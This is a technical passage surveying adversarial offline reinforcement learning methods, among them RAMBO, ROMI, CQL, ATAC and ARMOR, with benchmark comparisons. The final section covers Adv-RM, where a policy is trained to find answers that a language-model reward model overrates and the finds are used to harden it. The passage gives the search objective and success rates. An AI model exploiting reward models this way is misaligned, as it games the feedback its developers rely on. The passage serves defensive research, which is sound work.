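2. Start imagined runs of two or five steps from recorded states, using one of the five networks at random for each run.
3. Update the policy and critic 1,000 times on batches that mix recorded and imagined transitions equally.
4. Update the networks 1,000 times on the loss above, with 256 recorded transitions for the likelihood and 256 imagined ones for the gradient of V.
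5. Return to step 2, for 2,000 iterations in total.

RAMBO has no explicit uncertainty penalty because its loss does not use the ensemble's disagreement. A full run takes 24 to 30 hours on half a GPU.

In a one-dimensional example, actions range from −1 to 1, the reward equals the current state, and the next state depends only on the action. The data contain only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, and the best of these is 0.3. A model fitted by maximum likelihood extrapolates the trend and predicts that an action near 1 leads to the best next state, so a policy trained in that model chooses that action. After 15 iterations of RAMBO with λ = 0.03, the model still fits the data but predicts low states for actions outside the recorded range, and the policy chooses about 0.3.

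The policy would choose 0.3 even if 0.5 were truly better, because there are no data on 0.5. Like option C, the method avoids the risk of actions outside the data but also misses any benefit they might have.

In another small example, Rigter and colleagues compared RAMBO with COMBO, which directly lowers the critic's values for imagined states. The best recorded action was worth 1.5 on average. Over 20 runs, RAMBO averaged 1.49 and COMBO 1.41. COMBO is pessimistic from the start, which creates dips in the critic's values between the recorded actions, and the policy can get stuck on the wrong side of a dip. RAMBO's model starts out optimistic and gradually becomes pessimistic, so the policy can move past these regions early in training.

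### What the adversarial updates contribute

The main test used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Its locomotion part has four datasets for each of three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D: one from a random policy, one from a partly trained policy ("medium"), one with the experience gathered while training that policy ("medium-replay"), and one that mixes medium and expert data ("medium-expert"). A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. RAMBO's scores on the twelve datasets total 826.2. Setting λ to 0, which removes the adversarial updates, lowers the total to 694.4.

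This gap overstates the benefit. For the first total, 826.2, Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each dataset, tested the policies in the real environment, and kept the best. One setting, λ = 0, involves no adversarial training, and it produced four of the twelve scores in that total: HalfCheetah random and Walker2D random, medium and medium-replay.

Their results for each setting allow a fairer comparison. The table adds up the scores for runs of five imagined steps, with the same λ on every dataset:

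| Body (four datasets each) | λ = 0.0003 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 278.4 | 273.1 |
| Hopper | 290.9 | 176.9 |
| Walker2D | 170.8 | 234.2 |
| Total | 740.1 | 684.2 |

The adversarial updates raised Hopper scores from 47.5 to 92.8 on the medium dataset and from 36.7 to 93.5 on medium-replay. They changed little on HalfCheetah and lowered scores on Walker2D. Scores on some Walker2D datasets varied by 50 points or more between runs, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Still, the benefit seems to depend on the simulated robot, and nobody can predict it from the data.

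For teams that cannot test in the real environment, Rigter and colleagues tried a rule that picks the setting with the lowest and steadiest critic values. With five new runs per dataset, the total was 785.5, a modest loss. The rule is only a heuristic, but it uses only data from the training run.

RAMBO did poorly on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. It scored 67.0 out of a possible 600 or so over six datasets, compared with 45.8 without adversarial updates and 378.0 for the best method without a dynamics model. Copying the recorded behaviour scored 120.0. RAMBO's best setting was again λ = 0 on three of the six datasets, and every setting scored zero on two others.

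Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained in a learned model may be too aggressive and run into walls. If so, this is evidence that RAMBO does not solve the maximin problem. The worst model consistent with the data would predict bad outcomes for any path near a wall unless the data showed that path to be safe.

### A narrow range for λ

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, asked why λ has to be so small. They ran RAMBO with λ at 0, 0.0003, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, the task they describe in detail, the critic's values barely changed up to 0.005. At 0.05 and 0.1, they diverged to extremely negative numbers, and at 0.1 the gradient of the adversarial term exploded and training collapsed. Rigter and colleagues had reported the same instability when they set λ too high, but had not measured where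 it begins.

Qiao and colleagues give two reasons. A fixed λ cannot adjust to the constraint as a multiplier would, and the model gradient favours directions in which value falls steeply. They also note that the constraint covers only the dataset, so minimising the value elsewhere can drive it arbitrarily low. Leaving predictions outside the dataset unconstrained is also what makes new labels unnecessary. Far from the data, λ then mostly controls how fast the value falls, not where it stops.

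They conclude that the adversarial term does very little at its usual setting. That fits HalfCheetah medium-expert, where Rigter and colleagues scored 93.7 with the term and 92.9 without it, but on Hopper medium the same tiny λ nearly doubled the score. The figure they used for their selection rule on Hopper medium (the average critic value plus its variance over time) was 300.4 with adversarial training and 314.1 without. The critic's values alone are therefore a poor measure of what λ does, since the average can be similar for policies that behave very differently.

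### ROMI: the lowest value nearby

Qiao and colleagues propose a replacement called ROMI, which puts a floor under the pessimism. For each recorded transition from s to s′, it samples states within a radius ξ of s′ and finds the lowest critic value among them. The model should then predict a next state with about that value. The loss is

average over the dataset of ( E[V(ŝ)] − min{ V(s̃) : s̃ within ξ of s′ } )²

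where ŝ is the model's prediction. Suppose the recorded next state is 2.0 and a state's value equals its position. With ξ = 0.1 the target value is 1.9, and with ξ = 0.5 it is 1.5. However long training continues, the target falls no further unless the critic changes.

On its own, this loss would allow any next state with the right value, even a physically absurd one, and errors would accumulate over several imagined steps. ROMI therefore trains the model by weighted maximum likelihood on the recorded transitions. A second network sets the weights and is trained so that the resulting model also does well on the loss above. On two datasets, removing this weighting increased prediction error and lowered scores.

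The paper presents the lowest value within ξ as equal to the worst case over all models whose predictions are within an earth mover's distance of ξ from the best-fitting model's. The two are equal only if ξ limits how far each outcome moves, but the earth mover's distance limits only the average. A model could leave 90% of the outcomes unchanged and move the other 10% by ten times ξ. If there is a cliff at that distance, the result is far worse than anything within ξ. ROMI's worst case is therefore milder than the maximin problem's.

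It also applies its pessimism only at recorded states and actions, and relies on the network to generalise it to others. Qiao and colleagues prove that the learned value exceeds the true one by at most γε₁/(1 − γ), where ε₁ is the largest error in that generalisation during imagined runs. With γ = 0.99, an ε₁ of 0.1 allows an overestimate of 9.9. The proof defines the "true" value as the value under the best-fitting model's dynamics, so if that model is wrong at B, the bound does not account for the error.

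ROMI is much easier to adjust. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, training did not collapse at any of the tested values of ξ, which ranged from 0.01 to 10, and a larger ξ gave lower critic values, as intended. ROMI scored a total of 953.5 on the twelve locomotion datasets, against 804.1 for RAMBO in the same comparison, and matched or beat RAMBO on every one. On the nine datasets of the NeoRL benchmark, ROMI totaled 472.2 and RAMBO 382.8. ROMI's drawbacks are extra computation and the need to choose ξ before training.

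Count-MORL, which subtracts a penalty based on how often similar state-action pairs occur in the data, was a stronger competitor than RAMBO. It reached 927.5, about two points per dataset behind ROMI.

### ROMBRL: a policy that anticipates the model

RAMBO alternates between updating the policy and updating the model, and each update treats the other as fixed. Chen and colleagues object that this ignores the order of moves in the leader-follower game. In ROMBRL, the policy's update accounts for how the model will respond.

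Let θ be the policy's parameters, J the return inside the model, and ℓ the model's loss, which is J plus a multiplier times the amount by which the model exceeds its allowed distance from the best fit. (The multiplier now weights the data, so a larger value means less pessimism.) At the model's best response, the gradient of ℓ with respect to φ is zero. Differentiating that condition shows how the best response shifts when θ changes, and the chain rule then gives the direction for the policy's update:

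∇_θ J − (∇²_φθ ℓ)ᵀ (∇²_φ ℓ)⁻¹ ∇_φ J

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which gives the gain if the model stays fixed. The second term subtracts the loss that results when the model changes in response to the policy.

A small example shows how the ordinary gradient differs from the leader's gradient. A policy puts an amount θ, between 0 and 1, into an untested action, and the model estimates the reward per unit as φ, so the return is θφ. The model minimizes this return plus a penalty of ½(φ − 1)² for moving away from the best fit to the data, φ = 1. Its best response is φ = 1 − θ, so the more the policy relies on the action, the lower the model estimates its reward per unit to be. The ordinary gradient is φ, which stays positive until θ reaches 1, where φ and the return are both zero. The leader's gradient is φ − θ, or 1 − 2θ once the model has responded, so the policy stops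 at θ = ½, with a return of ¼.

The full method also adjusts the multiplier during training to keep the model within a fixed limit ε. The policy update then also accounts for how the multiplier will change. Convergence requires the model to learn much faster than the multiplier, and the multiplier much faster than the policy. Even then, the theory guarantees only a local equilibrium.

Computing the second term exactly would be impractical because a model with 100,000 parameters has ten billion second derivatives. Chen and colleagues use an approximation whose compute requirements grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

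With a fixed limit, though, the extra term should vanish once the model has fully reached its worst case. A small change in the policy then shifts the model along the edge of the allowed set, where the effect on the return cancels out (an instance of the envelope theorem from economics). The term can therefore help only while the model is still approaching its worst case, which in practice may be most of the time.

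Chen and colleagues compared three update rules on Walker2D medium. Taking turns gave the lowest return, anticipating the model with a fixed multiplier did slightly better, and the full method did much better. They attribute the large improvement to anticipating the constraint. But only the full method also adjusts its multiplier, a feature Qiao and colleagues found missing from RAMBO. Testing a fourth version that takes turns but adjusts the multiplier would have separated the two explanations.

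### Tests with and without noise

Chen and colleagues tested their policies with random noise added to every state change, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of that change. ROMBRL averaged 77.7 across the twelve locomotion datasets. MOBILE, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty, was second with 70.7, and RAMBO averaged 55.8. RAMBO did worst on Walker2D, scoring 13.7 on the medium dataset and 19.5 on medium-expert.

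They also used a dataset of 111,305 transitions to train controllers for a simulated tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The controllers had to make three plasma quantities follow recorded targets. ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for the best competitor and 167.6 for RAMBO. The simulator is itself an ensemble of networks trained on data from a real reactor, and its transitions are highly random.

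These are good results for robustness, but noise of this kind is a poor test for blind spots. It disturbs every state a little, whereas a policy that exploits a blind spot fails without any noise. Scores in the standard environment are more relevant. The table gives average scores there for the nine datasets that do not come from a random policy, as each paper reports them:

| Method | Source of caution | Rigter and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
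|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Penalty | 41.1 | 78.3 | – |
| Count-MORL | Penalty | – | 93.4 | – |
| MOBILE | Penalty | – | 85.1 | 95.9 |
| RAMBO | Adversarial model | 83.7 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| ROMI | Adversarial model | – | 95.7 | – |
| ROMBRL | Adversarial model | – | – | 92.8 |

The best adversarial models and the best penalties perform almost equally well. The ROMI paper reports a lead over MOBILE, but it compares them at one million training steps, while MOBILE's developers used three million. With the figure of 95.9 from a public collection of results, ROMI has no lead. MOPO's average nearly doubles from one paper to another, a bigger difference than any between the stronger methods. Adversarial training has so far made an uncertainty estimate unnecessary on these tasks, but it has not produced clearly better policies than a well-designed penalty.

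## Critics trained against the policy

RAMBO and its successors make the dynamics model pessimistic, which affects the policy through the critic's values. Developers can also train the critic directly to give low values to whatever the policy currently prefers. The critic's values then include the penalty, so developers don't need a separate uncertainty estimator.

### Conservative Q-learning

A critic normally trains on recorded steps. For each one, it moves its value Q(s,a) towards a target y(s,a), which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to this loss. Their method, CQL, minimises

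α · ( E_π[Q(s,a)] − E_data[Q(s,a)] ) + ½ · E_data[ (Q(s,a) − y(s,a))² ]

Both averages in the new term use recorded states. The first uses actions from the current policy π and the second uses actions from the dataset, so training lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of the recorded ones. The constant α sets the strength of both effects.

The size of the resulting penalty follows from a short calculation, if the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. In one state, let π(a) be the probability that the policy takes action a, and μ(a) the share of a among the recorded actions. The part of the loss that contains Q(a) is

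α · (π(a) − μ(a)) · Q(a) + ½ · μ(a) · (Q(a) − y(a))²

Setting its derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = y(a) − α · ( π(a)/μ(a) − 1 )

CQL therefore subtracts α(π/μ − 1) from each action's value, where π is the action's probability under the policy and μ is its probability in the data. This lowers the value of actions that are more common under the policy than in the data, and raises the value of those that are less common. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the penalty is α · Σ (π − μ)²/μ. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this sum as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, which is zero only if the policy matches the data.

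### One state with two actions

Suppose only A and B from the toy example are available, and the data chose A 90% of the time and B 10%. A's target is 1.0. The recorded steps to B ended in a state whose value the critic overrates, so B's target is 3.0, although its true value is −5. With α = 0.5, the critic's values depend on how often the policy chooses B:

| Policy's share of B | Penalty on A | Penalty on B | Value of A | Value of B |
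|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the data | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 50% | −0.22 | 2.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 100% | −0.50 | 4.50 | 1.50 | −1.50 |
| 0% | 0.06 | −0.50 | 0.94 | 3.50 |

As the policy chooses B more often, the penalty on B grows and B's value falls below A's. If the policy stops choosing B, B's value rises to 3.5, above its original target. A policy that always switched to the higher value would alternate between A and B forever, but one that moves in small steps settles at choosing B 46% of the time, where the two values are equal.

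In general, B's share of the policy in this example settles at 0.1 + 0.18/α. Raising α to 5 lowers the share to 13.6%, but no α brings it below the 10% in the data. CQL limits how far the policy can move from the recorded behaviour, but it does not detect that B is bad.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the critic's average value for a policy is a lower bound on the policy's true value if α is large enough. The required α is proportional to the estimation error divided by the divergence between policy and data. In the example, the critic values the 46% policy at 1.2, while its true value is −1.76. A larger α doesn't fix this, because it pulls the policy towards the data, which shrinks the divergence and raises the required α. The critic's value stays at 1.2 as α grows, although even the policy that copies the data is worth only 0.4. The theorem covers errors from small samples, which shrink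 with more data, whereas the error at B comes from a wrong estimate further along.

The bound also applies only to the policy's average, so it can fail for a single action. In the last row of the table, B's value is too high by 8.5. Leaving out the term that raises the values of recorded actions would give a lower bound for every action, again if α is large enough. But the critic would then subtract α even from the value of a policy that copies the data exactly.

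### Where the ratio is a poor guide

The ratio measures how common an action is, which can be a bad proxy for how well the data support it. A policy that always takes an action with a 10% share incurs a penalty of 9α, and the penalty rises to 99α if the share is 1%, even if thousands of records show that the action is the best one. This matters for datasets that mix a little expert behaviour with a lot of random behaviour. On two such mixtures, for simulated walking and running bodies, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose.

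The formula gives an infinite penalty to any action with no records in a state. A neural network can't reproduce that because it uses the same weights to compute the values of all actions. The real penalty therefore depends on how the network generalises. Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that CQL with neural networks may behave differently from a method that subtracts the ratio explicitly.

A common version of CQL replaces the policy's average with log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summed over all actions. This lowers each action's value with a pressure proportional to exp(Q). If A has a value of 1.0 and B has a value of 3.0, B gets 88% of the downward pressure even before the policy has moved toward it. According to Brandfonbrener and colleagues, as α grows without limit, this version chooses the most common recorded action in each state. That is safer than what can happen with an explicit uncertainty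 penalty, where a very large weight can send the policy into a blind spot.

### COMBO: the same term on imagined states

CQL never trains its critic on states outside the dataset, although the policy may reach such states when it is deployed. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, apply the CQL term to runs inside a dynamics model. The critic's values go down on the states and actions the policy visits in imagination and up on the recorded ones. For a tabular critic, the implied penalty is

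β · ( ρ(s,a) − d(s,a) ) / ( f · d(s,a) + (1 − f) · ρ(s,a) )

where ρ is how often the imagined runs visit a state-action pair, d is how often the dataset contains it, f is the share of recorded data in each training batch, and β sets the strength. (The formula assumes that the current policy also generates the imagined training data.)

With f = ½, a pair that occurs only in imagination gets a penalty of 2β, a pair that occurs only in the data gets a bonus of 2β, and a pair that is equally common in both gets neither. Unlike CQL's ratio, this penalty has an upper limit. It also contains no more information than a membership label, so if the policy visited both B and C in imagination and the data contained neither, both would lose 2β. But COMBO penalises B without needing an estimator to flag it, whereas MOPO's penalty misses B when the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction.

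Yu and colleagues designed COMBO this way because they found uncertainty estimates unreliable. On two tasks that required the agent to do something new, the largest variance in the ensemble, which MOPO uses as its uncertainty estimate, predicted the model's true error poorly. In one task, the data came from a simulated two-legged runner that had learned to run fast, and the agent had to jump as high as possible. COMBO's return was 5,309, compared with 4,017 for MOPO, 741 for CQL and 1,809 for the best run in the data. In another test, the data came from a robot arm rewarded for opening a door, and the agent had to close it. COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, MOPO 66% and CQL 37%.

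The gap to CQL is good evidence for training on imagined states, since both methods use the same kind of penalty. Poor uncertainty estimates are a plausible cause of the gap to MOPO, but the experiment didn't test MOPO with better ones.

### Pessimism that arrives too early

The earlier small test, in which COMBO did slightly worse than RAMBO, shows a drawback of lowering the critic's values from the start. The agent takes a single action between −1 and 1. The data cover four narrow bands of actions, with average rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5. Every action well outside the bands earns 0.5.

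COMBO's critic assigns very low values to the gaps between the bands almost immediately, while RAMBO's critic lowers those values only gradually. In the COMBO run that Rigter and colleagues plot, the policy got stuck in the band worth 1.25.

The reported means and standard deviations over 20 runs each (1.41 ± 0.12 for COMBO and 1.49 ± 0.05 for RAMBO) are close to what would result if seven COMBO runs and one RAMBO run ended in the second-best band and the rest in the best. So COMBO probably missed the best band in about a third of its runs, scoring 0.25 lower each time, and did as well as RAMBO in the others. Rigter and colleagues tried five values of β, the strength of COMBO's penalty, and kept the best, so a badly chosen β does not explain the result. They suggest that other offline algorithms could also introduce pessimism gradually, and acknowledge that RAMBO may need more iterations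 because it does so.

### Relative pessimism

A pessimistic critic can underestimate every policy, including the one that collected the data. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) avoid this with ATAC, a method that applies pessimism to the difference in value between the learned policy and the data-collecting policy μ. The critic must fit the data and, within that limit, rate the learned policy as low as possible relative to μ.

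Let f be the critic and f(s,π) its average value for the policy's actions in state s. Two quantities define the game:

- L(π,f) = E_data[ f(s,π) − f(s,a) ] is the policy's advantage over the recorded actions, according to the critic.
- E(π,f) is the critic's average squared error against its own targets on the recorded steps. It is zero if the critic's values agree with the recorded rewards and next states.

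In ATAC, the critic f^π minimises L(π,f) + β · E(π,f), and the policy maximises L(π,f^π), accounting for the critic's response. This makes training a leader-follower game with the policy as leader. L is the same difference that CQL adds to its loss, but ATAC trains its critic to match targets computed from that same critic, while CQL takes its targets from the previous round.

#### Why the result cannot be worse than the data policy

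The proof assumes unlimited data, a critic class that contains the true value function Q^π of every policy considered, and a policy class that contains μ. It has three steps.

1. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, states that L(π,Q^π) = (1 − γ) · (J(π) − J(μ)), where J is the true return. With the true values, L therefore measures the policy's real advantage over μ.
2. Q^π fits the data perfectly, so E(π,Q^π) = 0. The critic minimises L + βE, and Q^π is one of its options, so L(π,f^π) ≤ L(π,f^π) + β · E(π,f^π) ≤ L(π,Q^π). The policy's score is thus never above its real advantage, up to the factor 1 − γ.
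3. If π = μ, the two parts of L cancel and the score is 0 for every critic. The policy with the best score therefore scores at least 0, and its real advantage is at least 0 too.

The argument works for every β ≥ 0, a guarantee that ordinary pessimism lacks. When β = 0, the critic ignores the rewards. Suppose values can range from −5 to 5 and the data contain only action A. A critic that simply minimises the policy's value gives every policy −5, so the choice between them is arbitrary. ATAC's critic sets A to 5 and B to −5, so a policy that chooses B with probability p scores −10p. The best choice is p = 0, which means that ATAC imitates the data.

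With a larger β, the critic must fit the recorded rewards, and the policy can improve on the data. If half the recorded actions were A, with a reward of 1.0, and half were standing still, with a reward of 0, always choosing A would score 0.5, the difference between A's reward and the recorded average.

This gives developers a safer way to tune the method. They can start at β = 0, raise it in steps and stop when performance drops, without ever deploying a policy much worse than the one they already had. On a simulated hopping robot, ATAC beat the data policy for all but very large values of β. With limited data, the guarantee has an error term that grows with β, which fits this result.

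#### The assumption that fails

On datasets with human demonstrations for a simulated robot hand, ATAC did much worse than the people who recorded them. In a task where the hand moves a ball to a target, the demonstrations scored 86.1 and ATAC scored 0.1. None of the other offline methods in the comparison matched the demonstrations either.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the policy class did not contain μ. Their policies choose an action from the current state alone, but a person's next movement may also depend on what they did just before. If no policy in the class can copy the data, the third step of the proof fails, because no policy is certain to score 0. The proof also assumes that training finds the best policy and the worst critic, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks.

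The same paper directly tests relative against ordinary pessimism. On the nine locomotion datasets that don't come from a random policy, ATAC averages 88.0, and a version that minimises the policy's value outright averages 72.4. Nearly all of the difference comes from the three datasets that include expert behaviour, where a comparison with the data is most useful. Both versions had their β tuned in the real environment.

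### ARMOR: any reference policy

The data-collecting policy is often not the one a developer wants to beat. A hospital may have a treatment rule that it trusts, and records that mostly come from other rules. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend relative pessimism to any reference policy π_ref. Their method, ARMOR, solves

max over policies π of [ min over plausible models m of ( J(π,m) − J(π_ref,m) ) ]

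The plausible models are those that fit the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Choosing π = π_ref makes the difference in performance between π and π_ref 0 in every model, so the policy that maximizes the worst-case difference achieves at least 0. If the true model is in the set, that policy performs at least as well as π_ref in reality.

The data don't have to cover π_ref. In the toy example, suppose the reference policy chooses C and the plausible models put C's reward between −0.5 and 4.5. A policy that chooses A could then be 3.5 worse than the reference, while a policy that copies the reference can't be worse. ARMOR therefore chooses C and gets the reward of 2.5 that an ordinary maximin policy misses.

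The information that C is worth trying comes entirely from whoever supplied the reference policy. If the reference chose B, whose plausible rewards run from −5 to 3.0, ARMOR would choose B for the same reason, and the result would be guaranteed only to be no worse than −5. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove more generally that ARMOR cannot improve on a reference policy that is optimal in some plausible model, even a wildly optimistic one. They conclude that the reference policy defines the goal of learning and is more than a setting to tune.

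Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the guarantee on 14 datasets, using a reference policy that imitated an expert and often took actions the data did not contain. ARMOR learned a correction to the reference policy's actions. It was no worse than the reference on all 14 and clearly better on five. But "no worse" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient test when there are few runs and results vary widely. They also caution that the guarantee fails if the adversarial model's training stops far from the worst case.

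### Where these methods stand now

The table gives average scores on the same nine locomotion datasets, calculated from the results in two of the papers:

| Method | Bhardwaj and colleagues | Rigter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 67.2 | 82.1 |
| COMBO | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| ATAC | 88.0 | – |
| ARMOR | 87.6 | – |

CQL scores 15 points higher in the second column than in the first, though the algorithm is the same. The first column takes CQL's score from its original paper, which used an older version of the datasets, while Rigter and colleagues used results from a newer version with better recorded behaviour. ATAC's apparent 21-point lead over CQL may therefore be about six points.

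By 2026, all four scored below the best methods on this benchmark. In that year's comparisons by Qiao and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the adversarial models ROMI and ROMBRL averaged 95.7 and 92.8, respectively. Because CQL's score varied so much, a gap of five to eight points between papers is not strong evidence about any single pair of methods. Still, training the critic against the policy no longer gives the best results on these tasks.

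The progress of methods that use a dynamics model does not extend to mazes. On the six maze datasets, CQL totalled 303.6, COMBO 137.6 and RAMBO 67.0. COMBO scored zero in all but the smallest maze. Since COMBO and CQL use nearly the same penalty, COMBO's imagined runs are a likely cause of the difference. They helped when the task was new, but in a maze the model may predict a path through a wall.

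### APPO: the game with preference data

All these methods assume that the dataset contains rewards. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, play the same game when it contains only comparisons between pairs of recorded runs. Their method, APPO, first fits a reward model r̂ to the comparisons. A critic f then implies rewards of its own, because the value of a state and action minus the discounted value of what follows must be the reward for that step. Adding these up over a run τ gives

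r_f(τ) = Σ [ f(s,a) − γ · f(s′,π) ]

The critic minimises

L(π,f) + λ · E | (r_f(τ₀) − r_f(τ₁)) − (r̂(τ₀) − r̂(τ₁)) |

where the average is over pairs of recorded runs, τ₀ and τ₁. As in ATAC, the first term makes the policy look bad relative to the data. The second keeps the critic close to the reward model, but only in the difference between two runs. If r̂ scores two runs 4 and 1, a critic that implies 9 and 6 fits perfectly. This is reasonable because a comparison contains no information about a constant added to both runs.

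Earlier methods with a guarantee for this setting had to search over a set of plausible reward and dynamics models, which is impractical with neural networks. APPO needs only ordinary gradient steps for the critic and the policy.

Kang and Oh prove that APPO gets within ε of the best policy with a number of comparisons proportional to

C² · κ² · H / ε²

H is the length of a run. κ is large when big reward differences make people's choices almost certain, since the choices then reveal little about how big the differences are. C is the largest ratio of a whole run's probability under the best policy to its probability under the data policy.

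That last condition is hard to meet. If the best policy always takes an action that the data policy takes half the time, the ratio is 2 for a single step but 2²⁵, or about 34 million, for a run of 25 steps. Earlier work showed that learning from preference labels requires some coverage of whole runs, whereas coverage of single steps is enough when the rewards are recorded. APPO also needs unlabeled runs, and their number can grow with 1/ε⁴, so halving the error may take 16 times as many.

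The experiments used eight tasks for a simulated robot arm, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons of 25-step segments. A program that knew the true reward labelled the comparisons. Kang and Oh chose datasets on which an agent fails if it trains on random or constant rewards. On some other offline datasets, a pessimistic agent does well even with wrong rewards because it stays close to the recorded behaviour, so a good score there is little evidence that the reward model is accurate.

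APPO had an average rank of 2.125 among five methods. The next best, at 2.316, trains on the same reward model with IQL, an offline algorithm whose critic learns only from recorded actions. Average success rates over the 16 tests were 55% for APPO and 50% for IQL, but which method did better depended on the task. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, where IQL almost never did. At sweeping an object, IQL succeeded 87% of the time and APPO 27%. Doubling the number of comparisons raised APPO's average only from 54% to 56%, and its success at sweeping fell to 17%.

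Kang and Oh fairly describe APPO's performance as comparable to the best existing methods. They compared it only with other preference-based methods, so the results don't show how it would rank against CQL or ATAC trained on the same learned rewards. The version they tested also uses the recorded next state instead of a learned dynamics model, so the theorem does not cover it exactly.

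## Reward models trained on adversarial examples

APPO fits its reward model once and gets all its pessimism from the critic. Developers of language models usually optimise the policy directly against the reward model, so the reward model itself has to be hard to exploit. Refitting it in rounds repairs a flaw after the policy has exploited it. In adversarial training, the developer first trains a separate policy to find flaws in the reward model, adds the examples it finds to the reward model's training data, and only then trains the policy that people will use.

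A policy trained to find a reward model's flaws finds far more of them than an ordinary policy, which seeks only high scores and can get many of those by writing good answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured the difference on 128 prompts. A policy succeeded on a prompt if it produced an answer that the reward model rated above average and a gold reward model rated more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The policy trained to find flaws succeeded on 92.9% of the prompts. The ordinary policy succeeded on 2.9%, even after three times as many training steps as gave the best results, and its answers were often good apart from quirks such as too much formatting.

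One advantage of waiting for the ordinary policy to find flaws is that every flaw it finds matters in practice, whereas a dedicated search may find flaws that the ordinary policy would never have reached.

The idea goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They observed that a reward function is usually static, while the agent it rewards may be powerful. They proposed making the reward function an agent too, which would look for situations that the learning system rates highly but a human labels as low-reward. They added that this agent would have to be more powerful, in a subtle sense, than the one it checks. Bukharin and colleagues note that the 2016 paper did not implement the proposal, and that human labels would make it expensive.

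### How Adv-RM searches

Ideally, the search for adversarial examples would maximise the gap between the learned score and the true one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking as a contest over this gap, and notes that the gap is unknown for a reward model, so human feedback has to substitute for it. Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues' method, uses a second reward model instead of human feedback.

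Let R₁ be the reward model under attack and R₂ the second one, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary answers to prompt x, meaning answers from the policy before any reinforcement learning. The searching policy earns

R₁(x,y) − λ · R₂(x,y), if R₁(x,y) > T(x)

R₁(x,y) − C, otherwise

for an answer y. The constant C is large enough that the second case always pays less than the first. Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, so that once an answer clears the threshold, the search mainly tries to lower R₂. Three invented answers show why, with T(x) = 0:

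| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10·R₂ | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it | 4 | 2 | 2 | −16 | Yes |
| Only R₁ likes it | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 10.5 | Yes |
| Both models dislike it | −3 | −4 | 1 | 37 | No |

With equal weights, the search selects the first answer, where the models disagree only about how good it is. With λ = 10 and no threshold, it selects the third, which fools neither model. The full rule selects the second. In the experiments, the success rate dropped from 93% to 16% with equal weights and to zero without the threshold.

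A filter then keeps the finds that R₁ still rates above the threshold and whose disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above that of ordinary answers. Adv-RM pairs each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that R₁ rates above average, and marks the find as the worse of the two. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and trains a new reward model from scratch on the loss

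−log σ( R(better) − R(worse) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is the usual loss for reward models. In the toy example, a model that scores B at 3.0 and A at 1.0 has a loss of 2.13 on the pair "A is better than B". The loss falls to 0.13 once A leads by 2. The pair therefore moves the policy from B to A, but it contains no information about how bad B is.

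### "Worse" is an assumed label

No one has judged the responses the search finds. Adv-RM treats them as bad because the reward models disagree about them, which can be wrong. Suppose R₁ scores C at 2.0 and R₂ scores it at −1 because its training data contained nothing like C. The search finds C, and the new reward model is trained to rank C below A, although C's true value is 2.5 and A's is 1.0.

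Bukharin and colleagues tested the inference with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained two eight-billion-parameter reward models on its judgements, in different random orders, and compared their disagreement with the gold score. On ordinary answers the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting quality. On the answers the search had found, the correlation was −0.70. The target model's scores were similar in both groups, so they don't explain the difference.

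Disagreement is therefore a useful warning when it is large but mostly noise when it is small. This supports using disagreement to select adversarial examples but counts against subtracting it from every answer's reward, as an uncertainty penalty does. Even where the correlation is −0.70, disagreement accounts for only about half the variation in the gold score.

Human judgements are a more direct check on the labels. Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced each answer, compared adversarial examples found against three large published reward models with ordinary answers. They rated the adversarial example as worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of about 50 comparisons per model. Some of the remaining cases may be ties, so at most about a fifth of the labels would be reversed. The second reward model in these tests was strong, and a weaker one might produce more false labels.

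Language models judged the adversarial examples less consistently. For one target, Llama-Nemotron 70B, annotators rated 83% of the examples as worse and DeepSeek-R1 rated 71% as worse, but Llama 405B rated only 24% as worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that answers that fool the target may also fool the judges. Llama 405B, the most lenient judge, belongs to the same model family as the target, so the two could plausibly share weaknesses.

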